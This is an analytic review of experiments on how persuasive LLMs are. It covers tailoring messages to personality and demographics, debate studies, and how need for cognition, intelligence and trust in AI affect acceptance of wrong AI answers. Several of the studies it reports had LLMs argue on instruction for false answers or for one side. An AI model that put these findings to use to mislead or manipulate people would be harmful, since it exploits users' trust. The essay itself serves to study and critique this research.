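*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that an LLM can tailor a campaign's arguments from a one-line instruction, work that used to require a writer for every version. In seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total, GPT-3 or ChatGPT wrote messages to suit people's Big Five traits, moral foundations, political views, or focus on either achieving good outcomes or preventing bad ones. The messages advertised phones, trainers and a weekend in Rome, or argued for exercise and climate action.

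In the test of moral foundations, 192 people read five speeches in favour of climate action, one for each foundation, and divided 100 points among the speeches by how persuasive they found each. People who scored one standard deviation higher on fairness gave the fairness speech 0.25 standard deviations more points, and the equivalent figures were 0.22 for authority and 0.17 for loyalty. There was no detectable relationship for care or purity. After a Bonferroni correction, the results for fairness (*p* = 0.001) and authority (0.005) remain significant, but the result for loyalty (0.026) does not.

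These people divided 100 points among five speeches, and nobody measured whether their support for climate action changed. Giving more points to one speech meant giving fewer to another, and someone who found all five weak would still have had to hand out all 100.

In a later, stricter sub-study, each of 320 people saw only one climate speech, written to appeal to either fairness or loyalty. The researchers used political views as a stand-in for moral outlook. People again rated the speech as more effective when it matched their outlook (a standardised effect of 0.23), but the match made no detectable difference to how much they said they would donate to the politician giving it (0.08, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.30).

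Most of the sub-studies compared messages written for different kinds of people, which can exaggerate the benefit of tailoring because a message written for someone's opposite may put them off. The final sub-study compared tailored messages with generic ones. Matz and colleagues already knew the personalities of 297 people and had ChatGPT write advertisements to suit each person's most distinctive trait. People who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. For trainers, the difference was not significant.

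Of the 33 effects the researchers tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were significant. In one sub-study, tailoring worked about as well when the researchers told people that an AI had written the advertisements for different personalities. But that sub-study had 471 people in three groups, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

### When the topic matters more than the person

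Tailoring can also fail because the LLM drops the most convincing point. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports three experiments with 618 people in total. In the first, GPT-4 wrote messages about flu vaccines and smartwatches for people high or low in openness and conscientiousness. Of the four combinations of topic and trait, only conscientiousness and vaccines showed the expected match. The smartwatch advertisement for people high in openness described the watch as a work of art, while the one for people low in openness mentioned health data, calls and payments. Most people buy a smartwatch for its functions, and participants as a whole preferred the advertisement written for people low in openness.

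In the second experiment, the researchers had every message cover the same main features and varied only the style. Matching the style to the reader then worked for several traits and topics. In the third, they found that some styles suited a topic regardless of the reader. People tended to prefer a lively, sociable style for music festivals and a warm, agreeable one for donations.

A trait can therefore change how people respond to a message without being any use to the persuader. Suppose people rate two advertisements for a festival from 0 to 10:

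| | Sociable advertisement | Quiet advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverts | 8 | 5 |
| Introverts | 7 | 6 |

A personality profile improves the choice of message only if the best message differs between people. Extraverts prefer the sociable version by 3 points and introverts by 1, so personality affects the response. But because both groups prefer that version, an organiser would do best to send it to all her customers, whether or not she knew their personalities.

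Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, compared messages tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity with generic messages and messages tailored to a person of the opposite type. In two experiments, 658 and 642 Americans each read six short posts from cancer charities, written by humans or GPT-4.5, and could divide a real $0.10 bonus between the charities and themselves.

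In the first experiment, tailored posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones, but they did raise more than wrongly tailored ones. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. The gain over generic posts was about a quarter of a cent. Six charities were competing for the same ten cents, so a tailored post may have drawn money from other charities without making people more generous.

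The ratings are weaker evidence that the LLM's tailoring helped. In the second experiment, people rated its generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness and its correctly tailored posts 4.93. They rated posts it tailored to a badly wrong profile lower, at 4.55.

### What a profile adds in conversation

Chatbots can adjust their arguments during a conversation, which might make them well suited to tailoring. When Hölbling and colleagues reviewed the research on LLM persuasion in 2025, they found only one study that explicitly tailored the LLM's messages to the person, so they could not pool results on the question.

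Salvi and colleagues tested it in their debates, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents, both human and GPT-4, knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts "astutely" to make its arguments more convincing. They compared everyone with people who had debated a human who knew nothing about them:

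| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the facts | +81.2% (+26.0% to +160.7%) |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% (−16.2% to +77.3%) |
| Human with the facts | −15.7% (−42.2% to +23.0%) |

GPT-4 with facts about the person it was trying to persuade was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive.

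The 81.2% combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the facts. Between the two versions of GPT-4, which differed only in whether they had the facts, the odds were about 49% higher with them (1.812/1.219). If half of people would otherwise have reached some level of agreement, that would raise the share to about 60%. This effect is substantial, but it comes from comparing only 150 people with 150 others and is just significant (*p* = 0.04), so it may well be an overestimate.

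Nobody knows how facts about its opponent helped GPT-4. Its arguments were similar in length, tone and readability with or without those facts. Salvi and colleagues suspect that it raised different issues with different people.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the benefit of personal information much more precisely in their large 2025 experiments, which tested three methods of personalization. First, they put people's initial opinion and their written reasons for it into the LLM's instructions. Second, they trained LLMs on conversations that came with these details and nine demographic and political facts about the person. Third, they trained a reward model, a second AI system that predicts which of several possible replies will persuade best, to use all of this information.

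Averaged over the three methods, personal information added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion on the 100-point scale. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Other changes to the chatbot added more:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the LLM information about the person | 0.43 |
| Training the LLM with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
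| Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open-source LLMs) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, of similar size | 3.50 |

Using personal information probably does increase persuasion, since the interval for its effect, 0.22 to 0.64 points, excludes zero. But the benefit is only about 5% of the average effect of 9.4 points. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so a whole profile added roughly as much as one or two more claims. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between the chatbot versions tested. Telling the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%.

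Moral reframing, one of the strategies Hackenburg and colleagues tested, persuaded people less than simply telling the LLM to be as persuasive as it could. This doesn't refute Jansson and Strimling's results. The personal information given to the LLM consisted of opinions and demographic and political facts, so it had to infer which moral foundations mattered to each person. Moral appeals may also have left less room for facts.

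### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because they compare different things. The well-known 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with a human, many of Matz and colleagues' results compare a suitable message with an unsuitable one, and the 0.43-point figure compares a chatbot that has a profile with a similar one that doesn't. Only the last comparison shows what the profile adds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes in its review of the field that other large studies also found little gain from tailoring when the generic prompt was strong.

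People may find a message more appealing without changing their opinion or behaviour. The matching speech on climate action, for example, had a clearer effect on ratings than on intended donations. *Sensed but Not Told* describes two charity experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality. This changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

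The benefit of a profile probably also depends on how much the LLM can learn without one. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people discussed their own opinions for several turns, so even a chatbot that started with no information could find out what worried them, which an advertisement can't do. In the debates, GPT-4 wrote only a sentence or two at each stage, and its opponents were defending assigned sides, so their arguments revealed less about what they thought. Six facts about them may therefore have been more useful there than in an ordinary conversation. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. An experimenter could do so by giving a chatbot the same profile for a single message, a short exchange and a long conversation, and checking whether the profile helps less as the conversation gets longer.

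*Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations* (White, Allen and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily the effects of conversation and tailoring can be confused. In the study, 1,952 people divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which charity evaluators rate as unusually effective. A personalised conversation with an LLM raised donations to the foundation by 46.6% compared with a control conversation, while a fixed message written by an LLM raised them by 28.7%. The whole dollar went to charity either way, so the LLM changed only how people divided it.

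The increase from the conversation was about 60% larger than the increase from the message, but the conversation was both interactive and personalised, and interactivity alone might explain most of the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same LLM, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. They measured political opinions, so these figures may not apply to donations. To separate the effects of interactivity and personalisation, White and colleagues would need a fourth group that had a persuasive conversation with an LLM that didn't adapt to them. This would be hard to arrange, because a chatbot adapts to people a little whenever it answers their questions.

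### Choosing what to say and choosing whom to talk to

A persuader can use a profile to decide what to say to someone or whether to talk to them. In political conversations, choosing whom to talk to looks far more valuable, because chatbots shift opponents' opinions the most. The 2025 experiments suggest that a campaign with a limited number of conversations would gain almost 6 points from each by choosing opponents instead of people at random. Telling the chatbot what those people thought, and why, would add less than 1 point.

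Tailoring may help more with short messages, which can't adapt once sent, and with people who have unusual moral views, whom a good generic argument may not reach. None of these experiments compared a chatbot that had people's moral foundations scores with the same chatbot without them. Until one does, the best estimate for a capable chatbot in a political conversation is that a profile makes it about 5% more persuasive. A campaign might still tailor its messages because LLMs make this so cheap, but one without personal data would lose very little persuasive power.

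## Decision style and the willingness to think hard

People who share the same values can still differ in how they make decisions. Researchers have used at least four different traits to identify careful thinkers, and whether these people are harder for a chatbot to persuade than people who go with their gut depends on which trait was measured.

### Four ways to be a careful thinker

Suppose a woman is buying a used car. She may say that she always weighs the evidence (a rational decision style) but find doing so tedious (a low need for cognition). She may be quick at working out loan repayments (strong reasoning ability) but know nothing about engines (little knowledge of the topic). A dishonest salesman might then mislead her about the engine but not about the loan.

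Researchers measure decision style and need for cognition by asking people about themselves, and reasoning ability with a test. They often measure knowledge by asking people to rate their own expertise, which shows how knowledgeable people feel rather than how much they know.

These traits can overlap very little. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people a need for cognition questionnaire, a two-minute intelligence test and two other scales. In their first experiment, no correlation between any two of these measures was stronger than 0.19, so people who enjoyed hard thinking were at most slightly more likely to do well on the intelligence test.

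### What careful thinking should do

When an AI gives a wrong answer, a person avoids it only by checking the answer and then spotting the error:

chance of accepting a wrong answer = 1 − (chance of checking × chance of spotting the error)

Need for cognition should mainly affect whether people check, while ability and knowledge should affect whether they spot anything. With some invented numbers, these are the shares of wrong answers that people would accept:

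| | Checks 50% of answers | Checks 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Spots 80% of the errors when checking | 60% | 36% |
| Spots 10% of the errors when checking | 95% | 92% |

Extra checking prevents many mistakes on familiar subjects but hardly any on unfamiliar ones, so a study that used only obscure questions might find that need for cognition makes little difference.

Arguments about policy work differently, because there may be no error to spot. Suppose a chatbot gives ten reasons for a policy, six good and four bad. A careful reader considers all ten and keeps the six good ones, while a careless reader takes in only three and accepts them all. The careful reader then has twice as many reasons to support the policy, even though she was more critical. If the chatbot had given only three reasons, two of them bad, the careful reader would have kept one and the careless reader would have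 kept all three.

Chatbots tend to resemble the first case, since they persuade best when they fill a conversation with facts and evidence. Careful thinkers might therefore be easier to persuade than other people, especially if they can't tell which claims are false.

A third possibility is that careful thinkers respond to different arguments than other people do, but are just as easy to persuade overall. People with a rational style might prefer logic, and those with an intuitive style emotion and stories.

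### Kidney markets and free trade

In the master's thesis *Durable attitude change using active processing*, at the University of Waterloo, Sheen (2025) tested this third prediction using a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. The chatbot argued that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. Sheen chose the topic partly because experts and the public disagree about it. In separate surveys, about 80% of economists supported the idea, compared with 44% of the public.

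In the first study, 632 Americans rated their attitude to kidney markets from 1 to 9. Sheen randomly assigned them to a control group, whose members each wrote a paragraph explaining their own view, or to one of four versions of the chatbot. Each version used either utilitarian arguments about overall well-being, deontological arguments about moral duties, emotional appeals, or stories. Participants could reply to the chatbot three times. They then filled in a personality questionnaire and the decision style scale, and rated kidney markets again.

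All four versions raised support. The utilitarian and deontological arguments, which Sheen classed as rational, moved people by 0.55 points on average. The emotional and narrative arguments, classed as intuitive, moved them by 0.58. Sheen then asked people for their attitude again three more times:

| Time after the conversation | People who answered | Chatbot groups' change minus control group's (standard deviations) |
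|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 632 | 0.42 |
| 1 week | 499 | 0.26 |
| 7 weeks | 449 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| 18 weeks | 350 | 0.13 (not significant) |

Sheen concludes that the chatbot changed attitudes for months, because people who had talked to it still favoured kidney markets more at 18 weeks than at the start (4.27 compared with 3.95). But by seven weeks the difference from the control group was too small for the study to detect. Sheen also reports, based on testing each group separately, that only stories still worked at seven weeks. The result for stories was barely significant (*p* = 0.045), the result for utilitarian arguments narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.08), and the groups did not reliably differ from each other.

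Decision style did not detectably change how well the arguments worked. Among people who heard rational arguments, the correlation between a rational style and attitude change was 0.10 (*p* = 0.11). Among those who heard intuitive arguments, the correlation between an intuitive style and attitude change was −0.04 (*p* = 0.53).

These results rule out a strong link but not a modest one. A correlation of 0.10 means that someone one standard deviation above average on the rational scale would move about 0.15 points further than average. With about 250 people, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 0.04 points less to 0.32 points more, and the upper end is over half the average effect. If people who scored higher on the rational scale responded differently to rational arguments at all, they were probably easier to persuade.

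Sheen also reports rational scores only for people who heard rational arguments, and intuitive scores only for people who heard intuitive ones. A full test of matching would check whether rational people responded more to logic than to stories. Sheen would also need to compare rational people who heard arguments with rational people in the control group to find out whether they were more susceptible in general. People with a more rational style gave more often in the 2019 donation study, but it had no control group, so it can't show whether they were more susceptible either.

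Sheen's second study, with 867 participants, tested a GPT-4o chatbot that argued for either legal kidney markets or free trade. It told people either why their own party favoured the policy or why the opposing party was against it. Both approaches were immediately persuasive, and about equally so. The chatbot was also about as persuasive on both topics, although Sheen had expected free trade to be harder to argue for because people would already have firmer views on it. A week later, the difference from the control group was no longer significant. Participants also answered a need for cognition questionnaire, but the thesis reports no result for it.

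Sheen suggests that talking with a chatbot makes everyone think actively about the arguments, so differences in people's thinking habits matter less. In the second study, however, people who could accurately recall an argument a week later had not changed their attitudes more than others (*r* = −0.01), while those who said they remembered the conversation vividly had changed slightly more (*r* = 0.12). This counts somewhat against Sheen's explanation, but people can keep a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it, so poor recall doesn't prove that they weren't thinking at the time.

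### Following an AI's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out their own. They tested it with seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this kind, a pen and a notebook cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 20p, but it costs 10p.

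In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o whenever they liked. For each puzzle, the assistant gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with access to the assistant got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone, by 11.7 points out of 100.

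People consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When they did and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates how often it misled them, because many would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without it. Access to a wrong assistant lowered accuracy by about 14 points across all puzzles. If it affected only the 53% of cases in which people consulted it, accuracy in those cases fell by about 27 points, which means that people lost a correct answer in about 27 of every 100 consultations with a wrong assistant.

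Shaw and Nave also tested which traits went with consulting the assistant, and which went with following it when it was wrong. One was need for closure, which is a wish for definite answers and a dislike of uncertainty. The odds ratios are for people who score one standard deviation higher:

| Trait | Consulting the assistant (95% interval) | Following it after consulting it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
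| Need for cognition | 0.65 (0.45 to 0.93) | 0.74 (0.36 to 1.51) |
| Intelligence test score | 0.70 (0.48 to 1.02) | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.44) |
| Need for closure | 0.96 (0.72 to 1.28) | 2.11 (1.05 to 4.25) |
| Trust in AI | 1.64 (1.14 to 2.35) | 3.47 (1.79 to 6.73) |

People who enjoyed thinking consulted the assistant less. They may also have followed it less once they had consulted it, but the interval is too wide to tell. Intelligence test scores predicted much better who would reject a wrong answer. An odds ratio of 0.23 means that someone who would otherwise follow 80% of wrong answers would follow about 48%. This roughly fits the idea that enjoying thinking affects whether people do their own work, while ability affects whether they notice a mistake.

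In the second experiment, where some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle, neither need for cognition nor intelligence reliably predicted following the assistant. But this analysis seems to have combined the assistant's correct and wrong answers, so it could have missed a tendency for intelligent people to follow good advice more and bad advice less. Across all three experiments, Shaw and Nave report that people with lower need for cognition and lower intelligence scores surrendered to the assistant more.

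The third experiment shows how much the situation can matter. Some participants earned $0.20 for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they got from the assistant, compared with 20.0% among other participants. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of puzzles when the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no assistant.

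Reasoning helps with puzzles like these because people can find the error from the question alone. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, instead asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. People can't reason their way to a colour they don't remember, so their best defence is to admit they don't know.

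In one experiment, 310 people could decline to answer any question. Those without AI declined 44% of the time, while those who could ask for AI advice, which was always wrong, declined only 3% of the time. In another experiment, access to AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Someone who is good at puzzles but reluctant to say "I don't know" could do badly in experiments like these.

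### An adviser that is always wrong

In the puzzle experiments, people could take an answer without discussing it, but in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026), they had to discuss questions with an LLM that was trying to persuade them. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions for up to five minutes each. On the first four, the researchers told the LLM to argue for the right answer every time with some participants and the wrong answer every time with others. On the fifth, they always told it to argue against the participant's own answer.

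In the second experiment, participants never learned the correct answers, and the fifth question was one each participant felt unsure about. An adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of people to switch answers, compared with 90% for one that had always been right.

The third experiment was a harder test of persuasion because the fifth question was the one where each person had given the correct answer they were most confident in. The consistently wrong adviser still persuaded 48% of those who had received no feedback, compared with 21% of those who had learned the correct answer after each conversation.

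The susceptibility questionnaire in the first three experiments had ten subscales, including need for cognition. In the pooled results, people who scored one standard deviation higher on that subscale were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. After correction for testing ten subscales, the link with changes in confidence remained significant (*p* = 0.009), but the link with switching answers narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.054).

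This is some of the best evidence that enjoying thought makes people harder to persuade in conversation, but the difference is small. Someone one standard deviation above average and someone one below would differ by about 8 points, compared with the 27-point difference that feedback made in the third experiment. Because the LLM argued for a true answer in some conversations and a false one in others, the pooled result doesn't show that people with a high need for cognition were more discerning. They may just have been more reluctant to change any answer.

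Participants filled in this questionnaire after the conversations, as in the studies by Sheen and by Shaw and Nave. A student who has just learned that an AI fooled her four times may be less likely to say she enjoys hard problems, which would exaggerate the link.

### Knowledge and confidence

In the wrong-adviser experiments, participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more confident and more accurate on questions in those subjects, but not detectably better at resisting the adviser. Most participants were psychology students, and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this may not apply to professionals.

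Professionals can instead be too hard to persuade. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which novices tended to follow bad advice and experts tended to dismiss good advice. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely than novices to ignore an AI's correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Some of their patients would have been better off if they had followed the advice.

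Confidence in a particular answer predicted resistance better than general expertise did, and it mattered more when the answer was correct. In the wrong-adviser experiments, the researchers estimate that people with a correct answer would switch 82% of the time if they were 50% confident and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. For people with a wrong answer, the same rise in confidence lowered the estimate only from 83% to 77%. Confident people may be more likely to have reasons they can use against the adviser when their answer is right.

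But having good reasons is not always enough. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) had 22 students from one Swedish technical class solve a geometry problem with a talking robot head. One of two experimenters in the room secretly chose its lines from a script. In the last step, a theorem the class had recently studied showed that one angle was twice the size of another. The robot insisted it was four times the size, and backed this up with faulty logic, the look of the diagram and its supposed memory of the rule.

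Every student showed at some point that they knew how to reach the correct answer, and 21 did so before the robot disagreed. Three still agreed with the robot at once, 11 gave in after a debate, and eight held out. The last two groups differed little in what they had said about the mathematics. Six of the 11 who gave in and five of the eight who held out had named the theorem and stated what followed from it.

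The groups differed more in how good they thought they were at mathematics. Before meeting the robot, the students who held out had rated themselves at 0.72 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 for those who gave way after a debate. The students who held out had also spent more of the time before the disagreement looking at the problem (92% compared with 81%).

González-Oliveras and colleagues stress that, with so few students, these differences are only leads for later research. Students may also have agreed just to end the argument. Still, the study shows that people can know the right answer, explain it, and then give it up. If belief in their own competence keeps people from doing this, it would protect them only when they are right, because a student who had made a mistake would defend it just as firmly against a correct robot.

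### Why wrong answers and changed opinions may have different predictors

In the puzzle experiments, better reasoning leads people towards the one right answer, so it should protect them when the AI argues for a wrong one. It may not protect people from changing their minds about kidney markets, because two people can both reason well and still disagree if one cares more about saving lives and the other about the exploitation of poor donors. Good reasoning might lead either of them to keep their view or change it, so a change of mind isn't necessarily a mistake.

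This could explain why intelligence strongly predicted who rejected a wrong answer in one study, while a rational style predicted almost nothing about attitudes in another. But the studies also measured different traits, intelligence with a test and rational style by self-report. Nobody knows whether an intelligence test would have better predicted the attitudes of Sheen's participants, or whether a rational style would have helped people reject wrong answers to puzzles.

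An experiment could separate these explanations by first measuring all four traits, then randomly assigning people to hear sound arguments for a policy, flawed arguments, or none. If careful thinkers are more discerning, sound arguments should move them more than other people, and flawed arguments should move them less. If they are merely stubborn, both kinds should move them less. If they absorb more of what a chatbot tells them but can't judge it, both kinds should move them more.

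Whether people choose to consult the AI also matters. In the puzzle experiments, people with a high need for cognition were safer partly because they asked the AI less often. In Sheen's study, everyone outside the control group had to talk to the chatbot. Search engines and writing software increasingly show AI suggestions that users didn't request. When Marcoccia and colleagues displayed wrong advice automatically, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, much as it had when people chose whether to ask. Someone who avoids mistakes mainly by not consulting an AI would lose much of that protection if the answer were already on the screen.

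## Trust in AI, personality and repeated conversations

In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers. Trust might also make opinions easier to change, but two 2026 studies appear to conflict. In one, by a team based mainly in Italy, people who trusted LLMs more said that talking to one had changed their views more. In the other, by a team at New York University Abu Dhabi, trust made no detectable difference to how much LLMs persuaded people.

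### Four weekly conversations

The Italian result comes from the Talk2AI experiment. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,080 conversations between 770 Italian adults and one of four LLMs (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3 or a small Mistral model). A survey company invited 2,545 people, and 814 finished all four weekly sessions. People who dislike chatbots were probably more likely to drop out, so the sample may include few of the most distrustful people.

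Each person discussed the same topic every week, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths. Before each conversation they filled in questionnaires on trust in LLMs, need for cognition and the Big Five personality traits. They then wrote at least 50 words about their own position and exchanged ten messages with the LLM. In the first three rounds the website suggested replies that challenged what the LLM had written, which may have made people warier.

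Afterwards they answered four questions with a slider:

- how strong their initial arguments were (conviction)
- how much the conversation had changed their views
- how much it had felt like talking to a human
- how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep instead of giving to a relevant charity

Answers typically moved by only about 10 points from one week to the next, and people who reported high conviction rarely reported much less later. The LLMs could still have changed people's convictions, because people first rated their conviction after the first conversation. If that conversation had lowered someone's conviction from 90 to 75 and the next three had changed nothing, their ratings would have stayed at 75 throughout.

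### What the measured traits explain

Carrillo and colleagues first predicted people's answers about changed views with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts conversations by a series of simple questions, such as whether the person is over 45. They started with 58 features, including traits, demographics and the emotional tone of the messages. The forest's predictions had an R² of 0.34. Trust in LLMs was the strongest predictor, and people who were more agreeable, more extraverted or higher in need for cognition also tended to report more change.

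The researchers then fitted a mixed-effects model, which allows for the fact that each person answered four times. In simplified form:

answer = measured features + personal offset + remainder

The personal offset is how much higher or lower someone's answers are, across all four weeks, than the measured features predict. Someone who always answers 20 points higher than other people with the same traits has an offset of +20. The marginal R² is the share of variation explained by the measured features alone, and the conditional R² also includes the offsets. For changed views these were 0.17 and 0.55, so the offsets accounted for 38% of the variation, more than twice as much as the measured features.

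It's tempting to read that 38% as hidden susceptibility, but the other questions produced similar figures:

| Question | Measured features | Stable differences they miss | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| Changed views | 17% | 38% | 45% |
| Felt like talking to a human | 21% | 43% | 36% |
| Imaginary money kept | 6% | 38% | 57% |

Some people would give more to charity than others even without talking to a chatbot, and some push every slider further to the right. Either tendency would produce a large personal offset even if everyone were equally easy to persuade.

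Besides traits, the 17% reflects which LLM a person talked to, the topic, and features of the conversation such as how much joy or disgust the messages expressed. Some of these are unknown until the conversation takes place.

When the researchers fitted a separate model for each LLM, the measured features explained 23% to 26% of the variation in changed views, and 15% to 19% for the imaginary money. They conclude that an LLM's persuasiveness depends on how its style combines with the user's traits. Overfitting is a simpler explanation, because each separate model had many predictors and only about a quarter of the data. If the models were partly fitting noise, they would explain more of the variation than the model fitted to everyone, and all four did.

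### Could the forest have recognised people?

The forest's R² of 0.34 is twice the share of variance that the measured features explained in the mixed model. The forest may have found patterns that a linear model misses, such as traits that matter only in combination. It may also have learned to identify individual participants from their features.

A forest can easily memorise the data it is trained on, so researchers test it on data it hasn't seen. Carrillo and colleagues used 5-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and predicts each part with a forest trained on the other four. They don't mention keeping all four of a person's sessions in the same part. If they assigned sessions at random, then when the forest predicted one session, each of that person's other three had an 80% chance of being in the training data, and there was a more than 99% chance that at least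 one was.

A person's age, household size and trait scores hardly change in a month, so together they work like a fingerprint. The forest could find the same person's other weeks and predict a similar answer, without learning anything about how traits relate to persuasion. If it recognised everyone perfectly, it could reach

R² = *k*ρ² / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

where *k* is the number of the person's other sessions in the training data and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from stable differences between people. With two other sessions and a ρ of one half, R² is 0.33. That is almost exactly what the researchers reported, and it would hold even if no trait had any connection with how much people felt their views had changed. A real forest would recognise people less reliably and score lower.

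If the sessions were split up in this way, the 0.34 overstates how well the forest would do with someone new, which is what a regulator or a fraudster would care about. The ranking of traits would be unreliable too, because a finely graded trust score identifies individuals much better than gender does. The data and code are public, so anyone can repeat the analysis with each person's sessions kept together.

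Trust was a strong predictor of felt change in both the forest and the mixed model, so the link is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Six moderators chosen in advance

Aldahoul and colleagues chose their six possible moderators before collecting the data and measured trust before anyone talked to an LLM. Each of their 1,523 American participants considered four policy proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, which gave 6,072 usable answers. For each proposal, the researchers randomly assigned the participant to one of six conditions:

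- an LLM that had leaned conservative on the topic in earlier tests, either instructed to argue that side or left to discuss the proposal naturally
- an LLM that had leaned liberal, with the same two versions
- an LLM told to present both sides
- no conversation

Participants saw only whether there was a chat box. After three minutes they chose to support or oppose the proposal.

The LLMs' persuasive effect depended on whether they were instructed to argue a side. When they discussed the proposal naturally, they moved people by −0.2 percentage points towards the side the LLMs leaned to (odds ratio 0.98, 0.82 to 1.17). LLMs instructed to argue a side moved people 10.6 points more. Averaged over both versions, the effect was 3.5 points.

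The table shows how much each moderator multiplied the persuasive effect, measured as an odds ratio. For the first five, the figures are for people one standard deviation higher on the trait. A figure of 1 means the trait made no difference.

| Moderator | All conversations | Natural | Instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in LLMs | 1.04 (0.90–1.20) | 0.97 (0.81–1.17) | 1.20 (0.93–1.55) |
| Familiarity with LLMs | 0.99 (0.83–1.18) | 0.99 (0.79–1.24) | 0.94 (0.69–1.27) |
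| Belief that LLMs are neutral | 0.96 (0.83–1.11) | 0.83 (0.69–0.99) | 1.26 (0.98–1.63) |
| Interest in politics | 1.04 (0.89–1.21) | 1.23 (1.01–1.49) | 0.76 (0.58–1.00) |
| Range of news sources | 1.01 (0.87–1.16) | 1.08 (0.90–1.29) | 0.89 (0.69–1.15) |
| LLM argued against own party | 0.51 (0.31–0.83) | 0.55 (0.31–0.97) | 0.48 (0.24–0.92) |

None of the first five was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The effects of two of them, interest in politics and belief in neutrality, changed direction depending on whether the LLM had instructions, and the researchers treat them as noise.

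The evidence that trust makes no difference is weaker than the first column suggests. Natural conversations had no persuasive effect on average, so combining them with the instructed ones dilutes any effect of trust. Among instructed conversations, the best estimate is that trust makes people somewhat easier to persuade, and the interval runs from a slight effect in the opposite direction to an odds ratio about 1.5 times the best estimate. The experiment makes a very strong effect of trust unlikely but could have missed a moderate one.

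Party was the exception. People moved 6.1 percentage points less when the LLM argued against their own party than when it argued in favor. This difference was significant after correction (*p* = 0.037), but only when the researchers combined all the conversations. They had predicted no difference, and the difference in their pilot study was in the opposite direction, so they want the result replicated before anyone relies on it.

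It also seems to contradict the larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which people who disagreed with the chatbot moved most. Different outcome measures may explain this. On a scale from 0 to 100, an opponent who goes from 15 to 35 has moved 20 points, but she still opposes the proposal if she has to choose between "support" and "oppose". Someone who hears her own party's argument and goes from 45 to 55 has moved only 10 points, but her answer changes to "support". Party is also only a rough guide to what someone thinks about a particular proposal.

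### Feeling influenced and being influenced

Trust can predict how much people feel an LLM has influenced them even if it is unrelated to how much their opinions changed. For example, a conversation might move everyone's opinion by 8 points, while people who trust LLMs rate its influence at 60 out of 100 and others rate it at 40. Carrillo and colleagues would find that trust strongly predicts self-reported change, Aldahoul and colleagues would find that it makes no difference to measured change, and both would have analysed their data correctly.

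There are good reasons to think something like this happened. Graham and Coppock showed that people are poor judges of how much their opinions have changed. People who trusted LLMs more also tended to find the conversation more human, which fits a general liking for chatbots that would raise their answers to both questions. Agreeable people may also be more willing to tell a chatbot, or a researcher, that the chatbot made a good point.

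Carrillo and colleagues partly accept this. They write that the answers about changed views reflect a subjective sense of influence more than lasting changes in belief.

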